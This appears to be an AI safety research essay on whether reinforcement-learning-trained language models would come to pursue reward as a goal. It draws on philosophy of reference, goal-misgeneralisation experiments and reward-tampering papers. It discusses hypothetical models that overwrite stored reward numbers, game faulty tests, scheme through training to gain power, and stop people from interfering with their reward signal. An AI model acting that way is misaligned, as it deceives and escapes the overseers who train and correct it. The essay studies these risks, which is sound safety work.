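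Even the narrower goal is only somewhat reassuring, because its danger depends on how long the model thinks an episode lasts. Mallen considers a takeover unlikely if the reward arrives after the model has built a single training environment. But if the model regards its whole deployment as one episode, it has far more time for a takeover.

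## What would it take for a goal to be about a number in one datacenter?

The stored number is the most literal candidate for reward*. A deployed model could in principle have the goal of making a number in some datacenter high, even though the model never had contact with the machine that stored the number.

### What the model would need

A goal about that number requires five things:

1. a variable in the model's picture of the world that stands for the contents of the store
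2. a rule that picks out the store, such as "the number at this address" or "whatever the update code reads"
3. conditions for its remaining the same store when engineers move, copy or erase data
4. a rule for which episode's number counts, since the log of a training run may hold millions
5. a link from the variable to the choice of actions.

It isn't obvious why training would produce the variable. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes model-based agents, which learn an explicit model of their environment and plan with it, from model-free agents, which only learn how much reward to expect from each action. It adds that the line is blurry because a model-free agent may model its environment implicitly. Even an agent with an explicit model may leave the store out of it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in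 Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model trained to predict its observations benefits from tracking a hidden fact only if some possible observation would reveal it. A coding model observes test results but never the disk, so a separate variable for the number on the disk would hardly improve its predictions.

A language model can also form the idea of such a variable without observing one, because its pretraining text describes databases, log files and training runs. In the same way, you can think about the contents of a sealed vault without seeing inside it.

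The rule for episodes is easy to overlook. A customer's session has no entry in the log because nobody graded it. If a model's goal is for the latest entry to be high, its goal is a better score on somebody else's coding task. To get a high entry for its own session, it would first have to create one.

As for the link to choice, the model can't read the store, so it has to act on expectations. If N is the number in the store and h is everything the model has read so far, it would choose the action a with the highest value of

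expected number = E[N | h, a]

Everitt and Hutter take a similar step. In their account, a designer's goals concern states of the world, while an agent's goals are defined over its history of actions and observations. To compare the two, they replace the value of the states with its expected value given the history.

Suppose the store holds 0.7 and the model thinks a script has a 2 per cent chance of writing 1,000,000 there. Running the script gives an expected number of 0.02 × 1,000,000 + 0.98 × 0.7, or about 20,001. Writing good code for the customer leaves the number at 0.7. A model with this goal would run the script, and might never find out whether it had worked.

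A model could also know exactly where its developer kept the logs but have no goal about them, if this knowledge never affected its actions. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, depends only on behaviour, so if an agent's behaviour raises the numbers in several data stores, we can't use the definition to determine which store its goal is about.

### Overwriting one copy

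Suppose the last training episode scored 0.7. The developer's software wrote this number to a log file on one machine and copied the file to two backups. Training and logging then ended. Months later, somebody changes the 0.7 to 1,000,000 in one of the three copies. Whether reward* rose depends on the rule for identifying reward* and, under some rules, on which copy the person changed.

| Reward* is … | After overwriting the original | After overwriting a backup |
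|---|---|---|
| the number at the original address | Rose to 1,000,000 | Did not rise |
| the number in the original memory cells | May not have risen | Did not rise |
| the latest entry in the run's official log file | Rose to 1,000,000 | Did not rise, unless the developer restores the log from that backup |
| the latest entry in the run's log, with all three files as mere copies | Did not rise; one copy is wrong | Did not rise; one copy is wrong |
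| the highest number in any copy | Rose to 1,000,000 | Rose to 1,000,000 |
| whatever feeds the update | Had no value before or after | Had no value before or after |
| the score the grader gave the last episode | Still 0.7 | Still 0.7 |
| the entry for the current session | Had no value before or after | Had no value before or after |

The answer for the memory cells is uncertain because solid-state drives usually write new data to fresh cells and erase the old ones later. The address then returns 1,000,000 while the old cells still hold 0.7.

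The two rows about the log differ as an author's only manuscript and a printed copy of the novel do. Changing a word in the manuscript may change the novel, but changing a word in one printed copy spoils only that copy.

Even "the number at this address" needs a convention for reading the bits. Computers use different formats for whole numbers and for decimals. If the intruder tries to raise the number by writing 1,000,000 in the common 32-bit format for whole numbers, a program that reads those bits in the 32-bit format for decimals gets about 1.4 × 10⁻³⁹, which is almost zero.

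The rules can also give different results when nobody tampers with anything. Suppose engineers move the log to a new machine and give the old one to another team, whose software happens to write a temperature of 31 at the old address. Reward* is now 31 by the address rule but still 0.7 by the official-log rule. If the engineers reformat the old disk instead, it survives but holds no number.

During training, all these rules except the one about memory cells would normally have given the same number for the latest episode once the software had made its copies. So what could make a model's goal about one of these rules rather than another?

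### Theories of reference

On a descriptive account of reference, in the tradition of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it. If the same is true of goals, a model's goal would be about whatever fits the model's own description of reward. If that description is "the number that the update code reads", the goal has no referent once updates stop, but if it is "the latest entry in the reward log", the goal has a referent for as long as the log exists.

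Saul Kripke objected to descriptive accounts of names in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970. Most people know only that Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had actually done the work. The descriptive account would then imply that people who say "Gödel" have been talking about Schmidt, which seems wrong. Kripke suggested that a name refers to a person through a chain of speakers that leads back to when the person was first given the name.

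A model's description of its own training could be wrong in the same way. Suppose it describes the update code as reading the log file, when the code actually read a separate number in working memory and the log was only for engineers. Then nothing fits the description exactly. On a causal account, the goal would be about whatever actually shaped it, regardless of the description.

This seems promising, because training did shape the goal. It also excludes the log file and the backups, unless the model picked up the idea of them from text, because nothing in them ever affected the weights. But many candidates remain, because every link in the chain from the finished task to the changed weights helped shape the goal.

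In *Language and Reality* (1987), Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call the corresponding difficulty about names the "qua problem" (*qua* is Latin for "as"). Suppose you point at a cat and name it. Light from the cat's fur, the front half of the cat, and the cat as it is at that moment all cause your experience, so causation alone doesn't explain why the name refers to the whole animal over its whole life. Devitt and Sterelny answer that the person who gives the name must think of its bearer under some category, such as "animal", which puts some description back into the causal account.

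When a goal comes from training, nobody supplies the category. The training algorithm multiplies a gradient by a number without classifying the cause of that number as a score, a file or a finished task. Any category has to come from the model's concepts, which it formed largely from human writing. If the model represents its success as "passing the tests", that is some evidence that its goal is about the tests, even though the number in working memory caused the update more directly.

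On teleological accounts, what a representation is about depends on what it is for. Fred Dretske's well-known example is bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them down towards water with little oxygen, which is toxic to them. Ruth Millikan argues that the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-poor water rather than the direction of the magnetic field, because oxygen-poor water is what had to be there for the behaviour to help the bacteria survive. Karen Neander, who discusses a similar case about frogs catching flies, gives more weight to what the animal's senses can detect.

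The same two approaches give different answers for a coding model. One picks out what had to be true for training to strengthen the model's behaviour, which is a high number in the memory that the update code read. The other picks out what the model could detect, which is something in its input, such as the report that the tests had passed. Neither picks out a log file that the update code never read.

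None of these theories was meant for neural networks, and philosophers still disagree about them in the human case. But the theories do show how much we assume when we say "the model wants the number in the datacenter to be high." To check such a claim, it would help to know what the model would protect, copy or overwrite if it had the chance, and which descriptions it used in deciding.

### The box and the camera

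*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) treats a related problem as one about evidence. It considers an idealised agent that learns its goal from its observations. People send the agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what that is. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

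Michael Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. There are at least two hypotheses about where its reward comes from:

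- The distal model is that reward equals the number on the box.
- The proximal model is that reward equals the number the camera sees.

"Distal" means far from the agent's own computation and "proximal" means close to it. Cohen took the terms from the philosophical problem of distal content, which the magnetic bacteria also illustrate.

So far both models fit all the agent's experience. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.4. It receives 0.9, so the distal model is false. From then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera records. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that always has a reason to take more energy, because more energy can always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people will interfere with its camera.

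The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen went through in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so sees the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out thinking that the distal model is far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments to test the two models cost it little.
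5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan for taking control of its reward would work.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents if it is possible to win.

Cohen accepts that some agents would violate these assumptions. For an agent that only plays chess, "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than "I am on a planet with a computer that simulates chess, and I get reward when it records a win", so the agent wouldn't bother to test the more complex hypothesis. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards might not test anything either, since an experiment would use up much of the time it cares about. Cohen also designed an agent that doesn't plan as the second assumption describes, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.

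An interviewer asked whether developers could cover the camera themselves during training and tell the agent that those numbers don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button", which fits the new data equally well. He thought that enough such complications might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to investigate this.

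The other interviewer asked why the agent would stop at the camera when it could change its own code. Cohen agreed that there are many proximal models, including one about the number on a wire and one about the value in a memory cell. But he said an agent that set the memory cell to its maximum would still expect people to notice and shut it down the next day. To keep the value high for a long time, it would also need to stop them from interfering.

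The interviewers also put Turner's and Ringer's objection to Cohen, that training selects for reward without making agents want it. Cohen suggested avoiding the word "reward". He argued that an agent that has to master one new video game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as information about what it should be doing, and that the agent can interfere with the physical source of that observation. He also doubted that an agent could get far more reward than any person unless it was trying to. Turner has since added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. Cohen's agent falls outside that limit because it models the sources of its reward and plans around them.

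This reply works for agents that observe their reward. A language model usually doesn't, so Cohen's experiment would give it no result. In the example of the three copies, an agent that received its reward from the original file could overwrite a backup, notice that its reward stayed the same, and rule the backup out. A deployed coding model can overwrite any copy, but it receives no reward afterward, so it can't rule out any of its hypotheses. Cohen made a similar point about experiments in which agents stop seeing reward after training. He thought this may make it impossible for them to test their hypotheses and would limit their usefulness for some purposes.

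### Future outputs and present judgement

Everitt and colleagues ask what an agent that already tries to maximise reward would gain by tampering. They don't address whether training would produce such an agent. They define reward as something the agent receives, and they mostly consider agents that keep learning while they act.

Their main distinction is between two ways to judge the future. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t and let Θₜ be the reward function that is installed at that time. A standard agent maximises the sum of future outputs:

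R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ₊₁) + R(Sₜ₊₂; Θₜ₊₂) + …

A current-function agent judges the same future states by the function installed now:

R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ) + R(Sₜ₊₂; Θₜ) + …

Only the standard agent gains by installing a reward function that gives higher rewards. Everitt and colleagues trace the current-function design to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite all their own code, including their reward function.

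They illustrate it with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the first reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the two values by stepping on special tiles. With one diamond and two rocks, the possible results score as follows.

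| Reward function | Only the diamond | Only the rocks | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Corrected version (rocks −1, diamonds +1) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| After tampering (both +1) | +1 | +2 | +3 |

The standard agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything. Current-function agents don't. One type takes into account that a corrected function would change its later actions. It judges the future by the mistaken function, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. The other type plans as though its present function will guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It gets the correction on its way and collects the diamond.

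Judging futures by the current reward function prevents tampering only under certain assumptions. One is that the function scores the state of the world without referring to the reward function installed at the time. Another is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A goal about a number in a datacenter fits neither assumption well. If the current function is "the number in this store", a future in which somebody has overwritten the store with 1,000,000 gets a score of 1,000,000, so the agent has as much reason to tamper as before. The number also isn't private, because engineers may read it and act on it.

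The grid world has special tiles because somebody had to decide which part of it was the reward function. Everitt and colleagues note that the basic mathematical description of an environment doesn't specify which part that is, so we can't tell from it whether an agent has tampered with its reward function or just changed something else in its surroundings. In a datacenter, somebody would likewise have to decide which files and parts of memory were the reward function.

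They treat tampering with the reward function's input as a separate problem. In another version of the grid world, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera, much as Cohen's agent holds up a piece of paper. One remedy, which they credit to Bill Hibbard, is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera's image. An agent that knows it has stuck a picture on its camera doesn't believe it has found a diamond.

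But the reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and further training can change how the agent encodes them. In their example, one version of the agent represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first encoding would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second version. Similarly, if further training changes how a model represents a store, and the part that turns this representation into choices doesn't change to match, a learned goal about the store may end up being about something else.

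Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that treat numbers from people only as evidence about an unknown goal. Such an agent gains nothing by writing 1,000,000 into the store, because a number it wrote itself isn't evidence of what people want. But the agent never observes the goal, so it can't learn from experience how the numbers relate to the goal. Its designer has to specify that relation in advance.

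## What must a model extrapolate, and from what evidence?

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning don't specify how past rewards relate to ungraded sessions. If training gives the model a goal about reward, the model has to extend that goal to deployment using what it learned on graded episodes.

### Functions that agree on every training episode

Let e₁, e₂, …, eₙ be the training episodes. A function f that assigns a number to every episode is a candidate for reward* if

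f(eᵢ) = R(eᵢ) for every i from 1 to n

Suppose f and g both meet this condition but differ on a deployed session. Then there are infinitely many candidates, because any weighted average of f and g also meets it. More episodes of the same kind don't narrow the choice. By Bayes' theorem,

P(f | data) / P(g | data) = [P(f) / P(g)] × [P(data | f) / P(data | g)]

Both functions predict the rewards equally well, so the last factor is 1. A learner that starts out considering f three times as likely as g will still do so after a million episodes.

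The classic form of this problem comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to anything examined before some future time t if it is green, and to everything else if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

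Grue-like versions of reward are easy to construct. No training episode rules out "the grader's score until training ends, and the number of commas in the output after that", for example, although nobody expects a model to pursue it.

The comma rule mentions a date, but whether that makes it needlessly complicated depends on the vocabulary you start with. Goodman made the same point about grue. Let "bleen" apply to things people examine before t if they are blue, and to everything else if it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that person the definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman instead proposed that we extend the predicates that people have often extended successfully in the past, and "green" has a much better record than "grue".

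A neural network also starts with something like a vocabulary. Its architecture and training algorithm make it more likely to learn some of the functions that fit the data than others, which is called inductive bias. A language model also has concepts from pretraining, where "score" and "the tests pass" are common and the comma rule is absent. Beyond these, only a training episode on which two candidates differ can decide between them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add chance, since the random initial weights can also affect which function a network learns.

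### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments on small game-playing agents show how these influences work. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 otherwise. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

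The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

The agent could have been heading for the tall wall at the end, rather than trying to go right or get the coin. Further tests showed that "go right" described its behaviour better. The agent's critic, the part that predicts reward, had instead learned to rely on location, so two parts of the same agent extrapolated differently from the same rewards.

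In other runs, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly on some of the training levels. Doing so on just 2 per cent of levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin in the tests, and higher percentages helped more. An agent that runs past the coin on such a level misses the reward, so the two goals lead to different rewards during training.

But a few such cases aren't always enough. In a maze game, an agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. The experimenters then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region around the corner. This made "go to the corner" an imperfect rule, but the agents kept using location until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that going to the corner still brought them close to the cheese, so pursuing the wrong goal barely hurt their performance.

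When no training case separates the candidates, inductive bias determines which one the model learns, and the result can be hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape. In more recent maze experiments, described below, shape usually mattered more.

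### An agent that could observe its reward

All of this can be true even when the agent can see its reward. Shah and colleagues studied an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere, lost reward for visiting an incorrect one, and could observe its past reward. During training, an expert bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

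For the test, the experimenters replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following its partner, accumulating negative reward and scoring far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could have responded to the losses by exploring, but it had never had a reason to stop following a partner in training.

This shows that an agent can observe its reward without making it the goal. But the agent had no pretraining on text, so unlike a language model, it had no prior concept of reward.

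Language models can also extend a pattern badly. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which a computer asks the user for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. In every example, the computer asked something before answering. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known.

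Sometimes the agent's own success creates the new situation. In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. The experimenters trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth collecting. In a 200-step test, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered periods without monsters and mostly collected apples.

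### Predicting the goal from the training history

The 2022 experiments showed that agents can learn the wrong goal, but gave little basis for predicting which one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tried to predict the goal from the agent's training history.

The experimenters trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different object. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on reward. The experimenters then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

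Training didn't specify how the agents should choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. If you fit one score per object for each agent, the agent prefers the object with the higher score in 89.73 per cent of the pairs that weren't used for fitting. This figure measures how coherent the agents' preferences were, not how accurately their training history predicts them.

To make those predictions, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, instead of the 4.8 million weights in its network. It then simulates how training changes those numbers. Each stage raises the value of the goal object until the simulated agent reliably pursues it, and divides the increase among the object's features according to how easily the network learns each one.

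A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a network learns about shapes four times as fast as about colours, and each stage of training continues until the goal object has a value of 5. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. A black cross is then worth 4 and a red ring is worth 1. The method turns a difference in value into a probability:

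P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(value of B − value of A))

So the agent would choose the black cross over the red ring about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose a second stage then trains the agent on the red ring. The ring already has a value of 1 because it is red, so training only has to add 4. Of that, 3.2 goes to "ring" and 0.8 to "red".

| Feature | Value after training on the red ring only | Value after the red cross, then the red ring |
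|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 4.0 |
| Ring | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Red | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The agent with the longer history still values crosses, values red more, and values rings less. Brown and Young found all three effects in their real agents. Earlier values persisted, the agents valued a feature more strongly when it appeared in both stages, and they valued the new feature less as a result.

They compared their method with several alternatives, such as one that uses only the last stage of training. Their method had the lowest prediction error in every comparison, including when they fitted it to agents trained in one stage and used it to predict the preferences of agents trained in two. However, a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order had only a small effect overall.

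The study used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze, with a single run for each training history. It also assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. To apply the method to a language model, you would need a list of the features that accompanied reward in training, which nobody has, and an estimate of how easily the model learns each one. But the results suggest that what a model came to value or understand before reinforcement learning could affect which reading of reward it adopts.

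### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who co-founded Aligned AI, has worked on what a system should do when its training data doesn't fully determine a concept. In *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer Armstrong co-wrote, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features. They use the term "model splintering" for cases where those features stop occurring together and the concept no longer applies clearly. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new setting while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

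The main example is death. People once defined it as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and went along with permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. An AI police officer with the old concept would arrest heart transplant surgeons for the "deaths" they cause. People responded by redefining death as brain death, and they would have to revise the definition again if doctors learned to repair dead brains.

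Some extrapolations are much easier than others. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong described a continuum from deciding whether a repainted car is still a car to handling changes in a system's whole picture of what the world contains, where it may be unclear what to do.

Armstrong's group proposes keeping several extrapolations until there is a way to choose between them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this in *CoinRun* with a method called ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"). After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward information. ACE compared the new images with the training images and produced two hypotheses about reward, one matching going right and the other matching getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for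 each hypothesis and pick the correct one, which supplies one bit of information. The agent trained further on the chosen hypothesis. A "prudent" version received no such help and pursued the average of the two.

| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.70% |

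The paper's subtitle overstates the result by describing it as solving goal misgeneralisation. The agent failed to get the coin on more than a quarter of levels, even if monsters caused some of those failures. ACE was also proprietary, and the tests covered a single game. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that the agent could recover both goals without new rewards and use one bit to choose between them.

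*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail for image and text classifiers. The method trains two classifiers to agree with the labels on the original data. It then finds the new, unlabelled cases on which they already disagree most and trains them to disagree there more confidently. The user sets a minimum for how often the two concepts should disagree on new cases. In tests on six datasets, a version with this minimum set to 50 per cent did best when the concepts actually disagreed on at least half of the new cases, but did poorly when they disagreed on fewer. The paper also reports competitive results on a benchmark for detecting tampered measurements, which is closer to the problem of reward than coins are.

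In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee et al. also learn several functions that fit the training data and then choose one using a few extra labels. But *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* (2024) found that how well such methods work depends heavily on the learning algorithm and the unlabelled data. In standard tests, using the second-best algorithm lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and adding more hypotheses didn't fix the problem.

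### What happens when reward splinters

Franklin and colleagues exempt mathematical concepts from splintering, and this exemption applies to reward as the R in the update formula. But which real-world number counts as R is a factual question, and in training that number occurred together with many features, from the finished task to the change in the weights.

Other features of training never varied. For example, the developer always existed and a grader was always available. Shah and colleagues warn that learned goals may depend on such "fixed" features in unintended ways. In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant trained when there was no pandemic might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange the meetings its user wants.

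Different events split the bundle in different places, and training can include only some of them.

| Event | Readings of reward that it separates | Can training show which one is reward? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty test rejects working code | Doing the task, and passing the grader's check | Yes. Reward follows the check. |
| The model can change the log but not the number that the update code reads | The logged number, and the number used in the update | Yes. Changing the log earns nothing. |
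| The model can overwrite the number that the update code reads | The grader's output, and the stored number | Yes, if the developer uses the episode. Reward follows the stored number. |
| The developer deploys the model and grades nothing | Nearly all of them | No. The session has no reward. |

An episode can teach the model which reading is right only if the best action differs between the readings. A random bug that corrupts the log makes the logged number differ from the real one, but if the model can't affect the bug, writing good code is still the best action under both readings. The episode must also have a reward. A deployed session without training has none, and if a developer grades the session and trains on it, it becomes a training episode.

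In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues could move the coin on 2 per cent of training levels and reward the agent for reaching it, but a developer can't reward a model for its behaviour in unrewarded episodes.

The closest substitute would be to tell the model that nobody will grade a session and then grade it anyway. A model that believed this and cared about the stored number would have no reason to write good code, so it would score badly and training would weaken that goal. A model that cared about what the grader would return if it graded the session would still do well. This works only while the model believes what it is told, because a model that learned to expect a hidden grade would do well with either goal.

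In a related case, Ngo imagined credibly telling an agent that its episode will be used for training only if it misbehaves badly. He argued that an agent seeking reward would then misbehave just enough for its episode to be included. Christiano answered that the misbehaviour would earn a low reward, so training would teach the agent to ignore its influence on which episodes get selected. Training can teach this only if it includes some better-behaved episodes for comparison, since a model learns nothing from a GRPO group with equal rewards.

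Armstrong's method would have a person choose when training leaves more than one reading open. In CoinRun, one reading is correct because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. Developers generally don't want a model to pursue reward at all, so their intentions don't make any one reading of reward* correct, though they can still prefer the safest. Redwood Research's proposal for a score that the developer fixes in deployment would, in effect, let the developer choose the extrapolation in advance.

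A model could also keep several readings and pursue their average, as the prudent agent does. In CoinRun this works reasonably well because both hypotheses give either 0 or 1. With reward, the average can be dominated by whichever reading allows the largest numbers. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.99 to the grader's output and 0.01 to a stored number, currently 7. Writing good code that the grader would score at 9 averages 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 7 = 8.98. Writing poor code that the grader would score at 2 and changing the stored number to 1,000,000 averages 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,002. If the model treats 10 as the highest possible reward, the average for tampering falls to 2.08, below the 8.98 for good code.

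### Is reward an unnatural concept?

Ngo had doubts about reward as a goal partly because he considered the concept abstract and far removed from what a policy observes, and so harder to learn as a goal than things the policy can see. He compared this to humans, who find it easier to care about their children than about their genes. He also thought that "make money" extends to large scales more intuitively than "get reward", partly because getting reward is a strangely self-referential goal.

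Christiano found the comparison with genes misleading, because models will understand the idea of reward during training, while humans knew nothing about genes as they evolved. He suggested comparing "have children during my life" with "have a legacy after I'm gone". People have both goals, although nobody observes their own legacy. Cotra thought it about 50 per cent likely that models would come to care about some version of reward. She thought Ngo's argument relied heavily on the intuition that it is strange for a model to consider what an episode would score if sampled, and she didn't share that intuition.

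Cotra seems right that the question is easy to ask. A student can wonder what mark an essay would get without thinking about how marks shape students. A model that has attempted thousands of coding tasks may also be good at answering the question. Ngo's point about self-reference is a stronger objection to other readings of reward, such as a model's effect on its own future weights, because these require the model to think about its own training.

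But an easy question can still lack a definite answer. A new CoinRun level still contains a coin for the agent to find. Money also still exists after a model's training ends, because banks and shops continue to use it. The features that together make something money can separate, for instance when a currency collapses, but this is unusual. The features of reward separate whenever a developer deploys a model without grading or further training, which is routine.

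Ngo's claim about large scales is also stronger than his critics allowed. Unlike money, reward has no natural zero and no agreed rule for adding up across episodes, because training compares attempts at a task and never requires the model to choose between a few good episodes and many mediocre ones. Suppose a model could bring about either 10 episodes with a reward of 8 or 20 episodes with a reward of 5. The second option has the higher total, 100 against 80, but the first has the higher average. If the developer had subtracted 6 from every reward, which would have made no difference to training with a matching baseline, the totals would be 20 and −20, and the first option would have both the higher total and the higher average. A model that wants as much reward as possible over many episodes has to settle how to combine rewards and where zero lies, while a model that only estimates what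 the present session would score does not.

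## Would training lead a model to such a goal?

A model can estimate what a session would score without having a high score as its goal. The main argument that training would give it that goal comes from Paul Christiano, and it concerns episodes in which doing the task and earning reward require different actions.

### Why tracking reward pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a faulty test rejects correct code on 2 per cent of tasks. A model that always writes correct code averages 0.98, while a model that writes whatever the tests accept averages 1.00. Let u be the share of episodes on which a model goes by the tests rather than the task:

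average reward = 1.00 × u + 0.98 × (1 − u) = 0.98 + 0.02u

Any increase in u raises the average, so training tends to increase u.

Christiano pointed to this advantage in his reply to Ngo. For him, the open question was whether gradient descent would find the better-scoring policy. He thought such a policy didn't look very complicated and put the chances at about 50-50.

Turner objected in 2022 that training can't strengthen thoughts about reward in an agent that never has them. Christiano asked why the same reasoning wouldn't show that GPT-3, an early large language model, could never learn to think about the meanings of words. Turner answered that text prediction gives a network exact gradients towards the desired output, whereas reinforcement learning doesn't. That difference is real, but it matters less in the coding case, because a model will sometimes write code that suits a faulty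 test by accident, and the update can then reinforce that behaviour.

A second argument is that every kind of task can strengthen a tendency to work out what the grader wants, while only maze episodes strengthen a habit that helps only in mazes. Turner himself noted this in 2022, using mazes and sonnets as examples, but added that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

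### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris put such arguments into a common framework in December 2025, which they called the behavioural selection model. Its basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", meaning some computation inside the network that influences what the model does. The framework traces the consequences of the actions that a pattern chooses. In simplified form, the causal graph for a coding model looks like this:

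actions → tests pass → high reward → update strengthens the pattern → pattern has influence in deployment → long-term power

The patterns most likely to drive a deployed model are the ones whose actions during training do most to bring about their own influence in deployment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three families of pattern that could do this well:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something shortly before it in the graph, such as reward.
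- Schemers want something that comes after it. They have some long-term goal, and they perform well in training because influence in deployment would give them the power to achieve it.
- Kludges are collections of motives about things further back, such as hard-coding the answers to tests or flattering the user. Together these motives happen to produce behaviour that scores well.

If one way of behaving in training is best, the best pattern in each family behaves that way, so selection on behaviour can't separate these patterns. Mallen uses the term "implicit prior" for whatever else makes one family more likely than another.

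He gives one such reason to favour fitness-seekers over schemers. Both have one goal that covers every task, but a schemer must also reason that it should perform well while this serves its long-term goal and stop when it doesn't. The second half of this reasoning is never used in training, so Redwood Research suggests that it might weaken or never form. A schemer might even "forget" why it wanted to be selected and come to want influence for its own sake.

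This reason is suggestive at best. If a computation never affects the model's output, the gradient doesn't change it. It fades only through the side effects of other updates, or through weight decay, a common rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. A capable model also needs general reasoning about means and ends for ordinary work, and a schemer could use the same reasoning.

Mallen doesn't claim that fitness-seekers are inevitable. Developers could prevent them, for example, with inoculation prompting, which means instructing the model during training to exploit flaws in the grader. In the coding example, a model that simply follows instructions would then also average 1.00, and the fitness-seeker's advantage of 0.02 would disappear.

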